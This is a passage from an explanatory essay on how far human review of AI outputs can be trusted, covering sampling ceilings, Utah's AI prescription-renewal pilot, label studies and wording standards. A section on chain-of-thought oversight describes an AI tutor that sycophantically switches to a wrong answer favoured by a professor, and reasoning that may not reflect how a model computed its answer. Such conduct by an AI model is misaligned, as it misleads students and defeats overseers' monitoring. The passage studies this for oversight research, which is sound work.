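*I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) divides a program along these lines. RealWorld is a model website with official test suites, and programmers rebuild it to try out new tools. The post defines success as passing those suites, marks the few properties proved in Lean, and describes most of the rest as "plain engineering". The tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, while a proof covers every case but only for the stated property. A login page could be proved to reject wrong passwords and still lock out every customer whose name contains an accent, if nobody had asked for a test or a proof about names. The post says the program is "Somewhat" ready for real use, which is a judgment that no test suite could produce.

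The pharmacist's three checks on the dose answer were all mechanical, so a program could have made them and freed her four minutes for something else. Detecting the danger she missed was also largely mechanical. A program that could read both the chart and the product information would have found that an evening injection came too close to the next morning's lumbar puncture. It could also have compared the latest creatinine result with the previous day's and flagged a sudden rise.

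A program could not have decided whether to postpone the puncture, delay the injection or treat the clot in another way, because somebody has to judge how urgently the doctors need the spinal fluid and how dangerous the clot is. A program also can't tell that a nurse guessed the patient's weight because he was too weak to stand on the scales, unless she wrote that down. The pharmacist could find out by phoning the ward.

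## Going from reviewed outputs to outputs nobody reviewed

A pharmacist can phone the ward about one patient, but not about every patient once the AI system answers thousands of dosing questions a week. The hospital will eventually want to use some answers without review. It will probably justify this by saying that its pharmacists have approved several hundred answers and found little wrong. That record may be good evidence about the approved answers but poor evidence about the rest, because somebody chose which answers the pharmacists saw, rejected answers may have been left out of the count, and the system may have changed since.

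### What a random sample can show

Suppose the hospital draws 250 outputs at random from the 20,000 that the system produced last month, and reviewers who never miss an error find nothing wrong. If a share e of all outputs is wrong, the chance of drawing 250 correct ones is (1 − e)²⁵⁰. For an error rate of 1.2%, that is about 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so a statistician would say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1.2%. (Dividing 3 by the number of outputs drawn gives nearly the same answer.)

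The 1.2% is an upper limit, so the system may have made no errors among the 20,000, or it may have made 240. A single error in the sample would have raised the limit to about 1.9%.

How much reviewers can conclude about unreviewed outputs depends on how many outputs they read, and hardly at all on the percentage. A department that reviews 1% of 2,000 outputs has read 20, while one that reviews 1% of 100,000 has read 1,000 and can conclude far more.

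Real reviewers miss errors, which raises the ceiling on the error rate e. If they catch a share s of the errors in the outputs they review, a clean sample limits only the rate of errors they would catch, s × e, so the ceiling on e is 1.2% divided by s. At the 44% catch rate measured for experts judging teaching videos, the ceiling is about 2.7%, or about 540 wrong outputs in the 20,000. For a kind of error that reviewers catch only 8% of the time, it is about 15%.

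| Outputs drawn at random, no error found | Ceiling if reviewers catch every error | Ceiling if they catch 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

### When nobody drew the outputs at random

The calculation assumes that every output had the same chance of being drawn. Most collections of approvals fail this condition.

A vendor who picks the cases can choose an unrepresentative sample without being dishonest. For example, a dosing system might be nearly always right for patients with healthy kidneys but wrong for one in ten of the others. The vendor selects 250 patients with complete records and one straightforward diagnosis, because experts can score those cases quickly, and few of these patients have weak kidneys. The experts approve every output, and they are right to, but the hospital has learned almost nothing about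 patients with weak kidneys, the group it worries about most.

A random sample also goes out of date, because it covers only the version of the system that produced it and the people who were using it at the time. A new version may be better on average but worse at one kind of question, and a system tested on a kidney ward may get quite different questions in an emergency department. Running the old cases through the new version takes little effort and will expose some new errors, but the ceiling from the old sample no longer applies, and the hospital needs a new random sample to set another.

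The selection is harder to notice when the AI system makes it. Many systems pass difficult cases to a human and handle the others alone. People who see only the cases passed to them can work out how often those cases needed a human, but they never see the cases where the system was confident and wrong. Finding those errors requires sampling the cases the system handled alone.

### An audit of the labels nobody had read

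*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. Each description comes with a claim about the product, such as that a laptop stand is silver, and a label that marks the claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. A program generated the labels. The researchers, who work at Amazon, then had 21 AI judges (seven models, each with three different prompts) vote on every label. The majority contradicted the label in 1,416 cases, and an expert decided those. The researchers kept the other 11,310 labels without anyone reading them.

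Scarinci and colleagues audited a sample of the unread labels instead of counting them all as right, which would have put the accuracy of the original labels at 92.6%. They *stratified* the sample by separately drawing 100 labels on which the 21 judges had been unanimous and 300 on which the judges had been split. An expert overturned 12 of the 400, all from the split group.

Twelve in 400 is 3%, but that overstates the error rate, because split votes supplied three quarters of the sample and only 59.2% of the unread labels. Weighting each group by its true share gives

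0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% ≈ 2.37%

The unread labels are 88.9% of the collection. If the expert was right about all the labels they read, about 2.1% of the final labels are wrong and about 97.9% are right. The same correction lowers the accuracy of the original labels from 92.6% to 90.5%, because the higher figure ignored the unread cases.

The accuracy estimate is a little less certain than the published range of 96.7% to 99.0% suggests, because that range reflects only the uncertainty about the split votes and assumes the unanimous group has no errors. The expert found no errors in a sample of 100 from that group, but its error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would make roughly another 1% of the whole collection wrong. A second expert, who saw neither the votes nor the first expert's answers, overturned only five labels, which would put the accuracy at about 99%. The paper reports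 that the two experts disagreed on five labels, but if one overturned 12 and the other five, they must have disagreed on at least seven. These uncertainties matter little for laptop stands. A hospital could use the same design with a larger sample of the confident cases, because nobody would catch an error there before it reached the patient.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system was to renew prescriptions, at first under full review and later mostly without it. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions, and promised to publish the findings.

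The system is a chatbot made by Doctronic. A patient confirms their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The chatbot looks up the prescription in a national database of dispensing records and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, and is not allowed to start a patient on a drug or change a dose.

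Accounts differ on how quickly the review was to thin out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. The contract settles the matter. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title, sets these phases:

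1. For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

A physician reads every renewal in the first two phases, though in the second the patient may already have the pills. The state has to draw conclusions about renewals that nobody reads only in the third phase. Even if the first phase had no errors, the error rate could still be as high as the 1.2% or 2.7% calculated above, and those limits hold only if the first 250 patients resemble the later ones. The office concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that it can't yet characterise the system's safety with confidence, partly because of "an unknown self-selection bias in users". The 250 patients also average little more than one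 per drug across the 190 drugs.

Doctronic had cited a much more impressive number at the launch, when Deseret News (2026) reported the company's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The agreement shows that this number comes from a study in which Doctronic's founders and others compared the system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of the visits, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 18% of the visits, the plans counted as matching even though the system and the clinician disagreed about what was most likely wrong with the patient. That may be fair, because different minor illnesses often call for the same treatment, but it suggests that the standard for a match was low.

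Urgent care also differs from renewing a long-term drug. The office's memorandum points out that missing information matters most in chronic disease, where the right dose may depend on changes in the patient's kidney function or blood pressure since the last visit. So the 99.2% was weak evidence about renewals, even if every match was correct.

### Why rereading the disagreements raised the score

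In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, the first or the second physician thought renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered.

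The second figure could not have been lower than the first. The first physician approved 91 of every 100 recommended renewals, and these counted as agreement without a second review. The second physician saw only the other nine and approved about six. If the second physician had approved none, the score would have stayed at 91%. A third physician, given the remaining three or so, could have raised the score further but not lowered it.

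The second physician overturned the first's judgment in six of the nine cases where the first hesitated. The first physicians may have been too cautious, the second physicians may have been too lenient (especially if they knew what the AI had recommended), or the cases may have been close calls on which good doctors differ. Whatever the reason, it would be surprising if the first and second physicians agreed on all of the other 91 cases.

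Suppose, for illustration, that the second physician is as cautious as the first and would also hold up nine of the 100 renewals. Three of those are the ones both physicians would hold up, so the other six must be among the renewals the first physician approved.

| Of 100 recommended renewals | Second physician approves | Second physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85 | 6 |
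| First physician wants more information | 6 | 3 |

(The bottom row follows from the reported percentages. The top row is the assumption, since the second physicians did not reread those cases.)

At least one physician would approve 97 of the 100, but both would approve only 85. The two would agree with each other on 88, slightly fewer than the 91 on which the first agreed with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The table shows how that could be true, but the published percentages can't establish it because they don't provide the figures for its top row.

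In a two-sided design, a second physician would read a random sample of all the cases, including the approved ones, without knowing what the first had decided, and a third would settle disagreements. This would show how many approvals another doctor would have stopped. Even if the doctors agreed, they could not make up for facts the chatbot had not collected. The memorandum notes that dispensing records lack laboratory trends, hospital discharge summaries and much else that a patient's full medical record may contain. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share the missing records or speak to a clinician, but let them decline. For certain blood thinners, it also proposed that the chatbot ask before every refill about recent or planned invasive procedures, a question nobody asked in the enoxaparin case.

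The report also covers the 28% of cases that the AI passed to a human. Physicians considered 69% of these properly escalated and 31% overly cautious. The state welcomed the caution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning moved all the overly cautious escalations, and no others, to renewal, the share recommended for renewal would rise from 72% to about 81%. But the system can't identify those cases in advance, so it would probably also recommend renewal for some that were properly escalated. The 91% agreement applies to the system before any such tuning, and the reviewers would have to measure it again afterwards.

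### Who did the reviewing, and who objected

The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which needs good agreement figures to move to the next phase. They may have been conscientious, but a physician the company pays has some reason to find the AI's recommendation acceptable. In March, before any results were out, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that the pre-launch evidence was limited and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, which includes outside validation of the data Doctronic reports.

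An early status page, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, described two other kinds of evidence. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its system and a clinician disagreed, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". That is reassuring about the disagreements, but the ratings don't cover errors that the system and the clinician both missed. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave also found potential weaknesses. Their cases were chosen to make the system fail, so they show which failures are possible but are not a random sample. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

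The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April urging it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because patients who keep renewing a drug without assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state invited the board to study the agreement rates as they came in.

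That is a reasonable answer for phase one, at least if the reviews are careful. It doesn't answer the board's objection to what comes later, because the pilot is meant to find out whether physicians can stop reading every refill. By June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, was also urging the board to argue for strong safeguards and for keeping physicians in charge. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

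### The position in late 2026

In July, physicians were still reviewing every refill, and Doctronic expected to move to automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By the autumn, the office had changed the rule for that move. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office agrees. This is a clear improvement because a seldom-requested group can no longer advance based on the record of popular ones, and a clean record would give each group its own ceiling on the error rate. The office also removed two drugs from the list, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the sedative butalbital. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and continuing past then required a new decision by the office.

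Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams. The company reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. As with Doctronic's 99.2%, the figure's usefulness as evidence depends on who chose the cases and what counted as agreement.

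The office's rules for this newer kind of pilot are stricter. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, which provides the second reading that Doctronic's approved renewals never had. To advance, a system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases. The number of cases matters because after 95 agreements in 100 randomly drawn cases, the true rate could still be as low as about 90%. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that outside evaluators would be part of the new programme, and under the office's rules every new proposal now goes to evaluators the office has approved.

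### More outputs can mean more harm

Even a correctly measured error rate doesn't tell an organisation how many people its system will harm, because that also depends on how often people use it. As Naito sets out, the number of errors that get through is

outputs × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a system handles 10,000 renewals a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Physicians review them all but miss 56% of the errors, so they approve 112 wrong renewals. The company then halves the error rate to 1%, and the improved service attracts three times as many requests. If the physicians still miss 56% of the errors, they now approve 168 wrong renewals a month, 50% more than before. Assuming the same share of errors does harm, more patients are harmed even though the risk to each patient has fallen.

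The rise is larger if physicians also review a smaller share of the renewals. With 30,000 renewals a month and a 1% error rate, 300 are wrong. Physicians who review a random 10% of the renewals and catch 44% of the errors they see would notice about 13. They would miss the other 287, and they would find even the 13 only after the prescriptions had gone out. Growth on this scale is part of the plan, since Oskowitz hopes such systems will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

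Naito argues that where errors can do severe harm, the absolute number of failures should decide what is tolerable. That seems right for judging whether the review can keep up, but it is too strict as a test of whether to expand the service. Without the expansion, busy doctors, who also make mistakes, would have handled some of the extra renewals, and some patients would have gone without their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. To weigh the benefit of fewer missed medications against the additional errors, Utah would need to know how many patients took their medicine because of the pilot. Three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for the later phases.

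## Writing the claim so that readers do not over-rely on it

Most people who rely on a reviewed output see only a short label, such as "physician-reviewed" or "with human oversight". Few patients in Utah, for example, will see the agreement figures for the system that renews their prescriptions. Their trust in the output depends partly on the label's wording, which can suggest far more checking than took place.

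### How readers respond to labels

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied the label "AI-generated and academically verified" in a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. One exam covers both halves of the course, microeconomics and macroeconomics. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions for the macroeconomics half only. The graduate teaching assistant who led their tutorials checked every item against the course documents and regenerated weak sections. The materials carried the label and her name.

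After the exam, a research assistant gathered comments from 36 students. Many had expected mistakes, but the label persuaded them to use the materials. They trusted the person more than the process. One said of the teaching assistant, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA."

Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to engage without ending their scrutiny, but the student comments they print are more mixed. One student became "more critical, not less". Another had been waiting for a mistake, saw the label and "relaxed", and a third was glad to stop fact-checking. Relaxing was sensible in this course, because somebody competent had checked the drafts. But the students would presumably have relaxed just as much if she had released the first drafts unread. Dang and Nguyen warn that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checking becomes cursory.

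The exam results are weak evidence about the label itself. The average macroeconomics mark rose by 0.73 out of 50 from the previous year, while the average microeconomics mark fell by 1.61. Macroeconomics therefore gained 2.34 marks relative to microeconomics, mostly among the weakest students, but most of that difference came from the fall in microeconomics. The students had also received new materials in three formats, so nobody can tell how much the label or the checking contributed.

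Experiments that change only the label avoid this problem, but their results conflict on whether human review raises trust. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions. Readers rated the answers slightly more reliable when the label named a doctor than when it named an AI system, and adding a doctor to the AI label made no difference. Every answer was chatbot text that a doctor had edited and checked, so the accurate label, which named both, earned no more trust than "AI" alone. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), "human-supervised AI" was the least credible of four labels on the same investment report, although the differences were small and did not affect how people invested. A second experiment suggested that credibility depended mainly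 on whether readers inferred that someone competent had reviewed the work.

Other results suggest the opposite. In the three studies of *Beyond Black Boxes*, a simple certification label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash. Participants were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Learning that the system was as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse, had about the same effect, and learning that it was better than a specialist raised the chance by 32.5 points. But patients may want a clinician in the room for reasons other than checking the AI, so the result may not apply to a label. In-Mind's *Human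 oversight of AI* says there is strong evidence that people are more willing to adopt AI when a human is added. It cites Reis and colleagues for this, although their participants rated AI advice no more reliable when a doctor was involved.

Whether readers still notice errors in a signed-off output matters more than whether the sign-off raises their trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Each person saw one authorship label throughout, or none. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. Fallacious comments averaged about 3.4 out of 5 when labelled "written by human" or "written by human with AI assistance", and 2.4 to 2.6 otherwise. Those two labels therefore made people more lenient towards bad reasoning, and people who saw them also finished about three minutes sooner.

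One of the less trusted labels was "AI with human assistance". Readers took it to mean AI ideas refined by a person, whereas they took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas polished by AI. Nahar and colleagues did not test review labels, but writers should choose their word order carefully because it can change how closely readers scrutinize a text.

### Policies that take the reviewer's ability for granted

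In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. The policies assume that people can recognise a bad output and will override it, but Green argues that the evidence suggests otherwise. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it for public review, before they adopt a system.

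The experts who judged teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, so "People cannot do this" is too strong as a general conclusion. Green's proposal needs only the weaker premise that nobody should assume a reviewer's ability without measuring it. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, reads the argument this way, as a point about assumptions "that need empirical support". In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, Nicholson Price, who worked on the survey about rashes, similarly warns hospitals not to assume that clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI patient by patient, even if patients want them to.

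Yorke's own experiment concerns an earlier step, the choice of which outputs reach a reviewer. Eight setups of the same model, GPT-4o, sorted 1,200 British parliamentary questions into 21 topics with similar accuracy, between 68.2% and 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to every setup, referring an answer to a human if its confidence score was below 0.99. The rule would have referred 0.9% of the answers from one setup and 41.0% from another. A government department using either setup could truthfully say that "staff review uncertain answers". In some setups, the score came from text before the model's final answer, so it was a poor guide to what needed checking. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they expect testing and oversight but do not consistently cover how outputs reach reviewers.

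### Professions that grade their wording

Accountants have long had to tell readers how much checking supports a statement. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits and reviews, distinguishes two levels. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for instance that a company's emissions report is free of material errors. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the report is materially wrong. The accountant must also summarise the work and warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower than for reasonable assurance.

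A separate standard, ISRS 4400, covers *agreed-upon procedures*. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, the accountant might report comparing 40 invoices with delivery notes and finding two mismatches. The standard discourages words such as "certify" and "verify" because readers could mistake them for an opinion. "Reviewed by a pharmacist" could describe work at any of these levels, and most readers will assume a higher level than the actual one.

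Borrowing the accountants' phrases without their rules would be risky. A pharmacist who approves a dose after four seconds can truthfully write that nothing came to her attention. The phrase is informative in a limited assurance report because the standard sets requirements for the work behind it.

The US Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) restricts the wording its examiners may use when they compare marks on items such as bullets to decide whether they came from the same gun. An examiner may report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners must not claim that the discipline has a zero error rate or that a match is 100% certain, and they may give a numerical probability only if they have suitable data. They must not use the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge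 or the law requires it.

Examiners may cite the number of examinations they have done as evidence of their experience, but not of their accuracy. The same rule would suit reviewers of AI outputs, since no one can tell from a pharmacist's 5,000 past approvals what share of errors the pharmacist catches.

The firearms rules took effect in August 2023 and were still listed as approved in January 2026 on the Department of Justice's page *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*. On that page, the department also concluded that the 2023 change to Rule 702 required no revisions. Since February 2025, under the department's *Testimony Monitoring Framework* (2024), evaluators have checked whether examiners kept to the approved wording in court. Forensic Resources' *uniform language for testimony and reporting for fingerprints* notes that the fingerprint version does not apply to state or local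 laboratories.

Critics think the wording is still too strong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making* objects that the rules "support reports of certainty with statements of uncertainty". The firearms document is open to this objection because an examiner may not claim certainty, but an identification means that they consider the chance of two different sources negligible. Jurors may not notice much difference between that and certainty. Banning claims of certainty is useful, but it doesn't supply the missing error rate.

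Under section 255.3 of the US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, an expert who endorses a product in an advertisement must have the expertise that the advertisement implies. The expert must also have used that expertise to examine the product at least as thoroughly as experts in the field would normally need to in order to support the conclusion. In one of the guides' examples, a car advertisement is deceptive because it describes the endorser as an engineer when their field is chemical engineering.

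The guides explain how the Commission applies the general ban on deceptive advertising and carry no penalties of their own. They would apply to a company that advertised its dosing answers as "pharmacist-reviewed", but not to the approval in a hospital's internal records. If pharmacists normally open a patient's chart before confirming a dose, a check without the chart would not support an advertisement implying that a pharmacist had confirmed the dose for that patient.

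### Two claims that regulators challenged

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a company whose AI system summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them.

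Under the rule for a clean random sample, 3 divided by the number of outputs read, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support "less than one in 100,000". If they caught only 44% of such errors, they would have to read about 680,000.

The FTC's order against DoNotPay became final in early 2025. The company had sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's complaint, it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

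Neither case was about a false claim of human review, but the same demand for evidence could apply to such a claim. Both companies had made statements definite enough to test. "Our clinicians oversee the AI" is so vague that a regulator would struggle to show it was false, so this kind of enforcement may encourage companies to be vague. Customers can counter that by asking for more definite claims.

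### The licensing statement

A proposal from AI research sets out a definite form for such claims. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope that people or other models can detect bad behaviour by reading it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that this involves several separate claims. Visible reasoning may not reflect how the model computed its answer. Even if it does, a monitor may miss what is wrong with it.

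In one experiment, a jury of three language models graded another model's analyses of possible security flaws as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer. For one model, the jury's grades matched a human expert's 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a coherent explanation of a flaw that did not exist.

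Li and colleagues therefore propose attaching a short *licensing statement* to each claim, setting out which uses the evidence justifies. The writer names the property claimed and the material examined, then lists every link between the evidence and the conclusion. Each link is supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported and not licensed if any is unsupported. If some are assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the writer should explain how to test the assumptions.

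Their worked example is a university that uses an AI tutor. The tutor sometimes switches from a right answer to a wrong one when the question mentions that a professor favours the wrong one.

| Link | Mark | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning reflects how the model computed its answer | Unsupported | Do not show it to students as an account of how the model reached the answer |
| The final answer depends on the written reasoning | Assumed | Treat the answer as based on the reasoning only provisionally, until someone tests this |
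| A monitor can tell which answers the professor's view changed | Supported, 22 of 22 cases | Use the monitor to flag such answers |

Even this careful statement is easy to read too much into. The monitor had the answer key, which a tutor answering new questions would not have. A rule that looked only at the final answers also got all 22 cases right, so the test does not show that reading the reasoning helped. With so few cases, the monitor's true accuracy could be as low as about 85%. The short version of the statement permits the monitor's use "on cases like these", but the full version permits it only "within the evaluated set". Li and colleagues disclose all of this, but a reader who saw only the word "supported" would miss it, so the numbers need to stay next to that word.

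### A licensing statement for sign-offs

The version below adapts the idea to human sign-offs. It is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It keeps the three marks but makes one rule stricter. An assumption counts only if the record names someone who will check it before anyone acts on the output. Otherwise, the link counts as unsupported. Without this rule, a nurse could take "conditionally licensed" to mean "probably fine".

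| Field | Entry for the enoxaparin answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the values the doctor typed, the product information recommends 70 mg once a day |
| Reviewer | Name, hospital pharmacist |
| Materials seen | The doctor's question, the AI output and the product information |
| Scope | Clearance, dosing rule and multiplication |
| Method and time | Recalculated the clearance, looked up the rule and multiplied; four minutes |
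| Independence | Read the output first; took the patient's values from the doctor's question |
| Known error rate | Not measured |
| Exclusions | The chart, including earlier creatinine results, platelets, other medicines, heparin reactions and planned procedures |
| Model version | The version that produced this output, as logged by the software |
| Expiry | After the first dose, or sooner if a new creatinine result arrives |

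The second part lists the links that someone needs before giving the injection:

| Link | Mark |
|---|---|
| The clearance, dosing rule and arithmetic are right | Supported by the pharmacist's checks |
| The typed weight and creatinine are right, and the creatinine is steady | Assumed; the ward doctor will confirm before the injection |
| Nothing in the chart rules out an injection this evening | Unsupported; nobody has the job of checking |

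The review supports the pharmacist's own claim. It also supports the claim that 70 mg is the recommended dose for this patient, provided the doctor confirms the values. It does not support giving the dose this evening. The record would not have shown the next morning's lumbar puncture, but whoever filled in the last row would have seen that nobody was checking for one.

Writing all this by hand could take the pharmacist longer than the review. The software could record her name, the time, the model version and the documents she opened, and the hospital could write the scope and exclusions once for each type of check. She would then enter only what differed. But prefilled entries could become untrue, just as a label can remain after the checking stops. A log showing that she opened the product information is better evidence than a box ticked before she started.

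### "Reviewed by a pharmacist" at three strengths

Once the record is in place, the hospital can choose a one-line claim that its evidence supports. The three versions below roughly follow the accountants' levels, from procedures alone to a positive opinion.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "A pharmacist recalculated this dose from the values entered and checked it against the product information. She did not open the chart." | A record of those checks, made at the time |
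| "A pharmacist checked this dose against the product information and the patient's chart and found no reason to think it wrong or unsafe to give this evening." | The same, plus a list of what she looked for in the chart, enough time to look, and a test showing that this kind of check finds errors and omissions |
| "In this pharmacist's opinion, 70 mg is the right dose for this patient and is safe to give at six this evening." | Her own conclusion before she saw the output, the full chart, values confirmed with the ward, and a high measured catch rate for errors of this kind |

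That evening, she could honestly have signed only the first. To sign the second, she would have had to open the chart, where she would have found the lumbar puncture. Stronger wording is therefore useful even before anyone reads it, if the hospital requires the evidence to support it.

The hospital can calculate the catch rate that the strongest wording requires. Suppose 95% of these answers are right and safe to follow before review, the reviewer rejects 10% of the good ones, and the hospital wants readers to have grounds for 99% confidence in an approved answer. By the approval formula, she must catch about 83% of the bad ones. Catching all of 16 planted errors would be reasonable evidence that she does, since a reviewer with a catch rate of 83% would manage it only about one time in twenty. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including facts missing from the output, and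 she should not know when the test is happening. Because people check less carefully when errors are rare, the hospital would have to scatter the planted errors among many ordinary outputs.

### Whether anyone reads the qualifications

A nurse with six patients will not read ten fields before each injection. Accountants have a similar problem. Carefully worded reports have not closed what they call the "expectation gap" between what auditors promise and what the public believes they promise.

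The evidence on AI disclosures is thin but suggests that readers respond to detail. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which news outlets' detailed disclosures about their AI use and human oversight led readers to check sources more. The disclosures also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred detail. A sign-off with gaps ought to make readers check more, but the risk of losing subscriptions might discourage a company from disclosing those gaps.

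The full record is mainly for auditors, investigators and the hospital's own safety staff, who have time to read it. The nurse needs to see the one exclusion that affects his next action, just before he takes it. "Planned procedures not checked: look in the chart before injecting" takes a few seconds to read. The software could also withhold the dose until someone confirms that they have looked, but staff who see too many such prompts will start confirming without looking.

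Detailed records can also lead readers to trust less detailed ones too much. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment, in which labels on AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. Ward staff who get used to seeing exclusions might similarly take an empty exclusions field to mean that the reviewer checked everything, so the form should not accept an empty field.

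### Whether hedging mainly protects the writer

A list of exclusions can look like a legal disclaimer that lets the hospital take credit for a review, then point to the line about the chart when something goes wrong. Some qualifications do work this way. "AI can make mistakes, so always use your clinical judgement" would fit every answer the system has given, so the nurse learns nothing from it about this one. A useful qualification applies to the case at hand and gives the reader something to do.

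Specific wording also makes a false claim easier to expose. If the pharmacist signs "I recalculated the clearance" without having done so, the software's log may prove the statement false. It is much harder to prove that she did not "review" the answer. She therefore puts more of her reputation at risk by signing a short list of checks than by making the broad claim, even though the list promises less.

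There is still a danger that a reviewer will exclude everything difficult. A pharmacist could check only the multiplication and list the rest under exclusions, and the record would be accurate even though the review was useless. The hospital should therefore set a minimum for each type of output, based on what the profession normally does, as the standards of the courts and the FTC are. If that minimum includes checking the chart, leaving it out is a reason to withhold approval of the dose, even if the record lists it under exclusions.

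### Questions to put to someone else's oversight claim

A hospital buying an AI system, or a patient whose clinic uses one, will usually have to start from a sentence such as "qualified professionals review our AI's answers". These questions should show how much lies behind it:

1. Which outputs does a person read, and do they read them before anyone acts on them?
2. If only some outputs go to a reviewer, what rule selects them, and what share did it select last month?
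3. What are the reviewer's qualifications for this kind of output, and what can they see besides the output itself?
4. What do they check, how long does it usually take, and who checks the rest?
5. Can they reject an output, and how often do they? (A rate near zero could mean an excellent system or an inattentive reviewer.)
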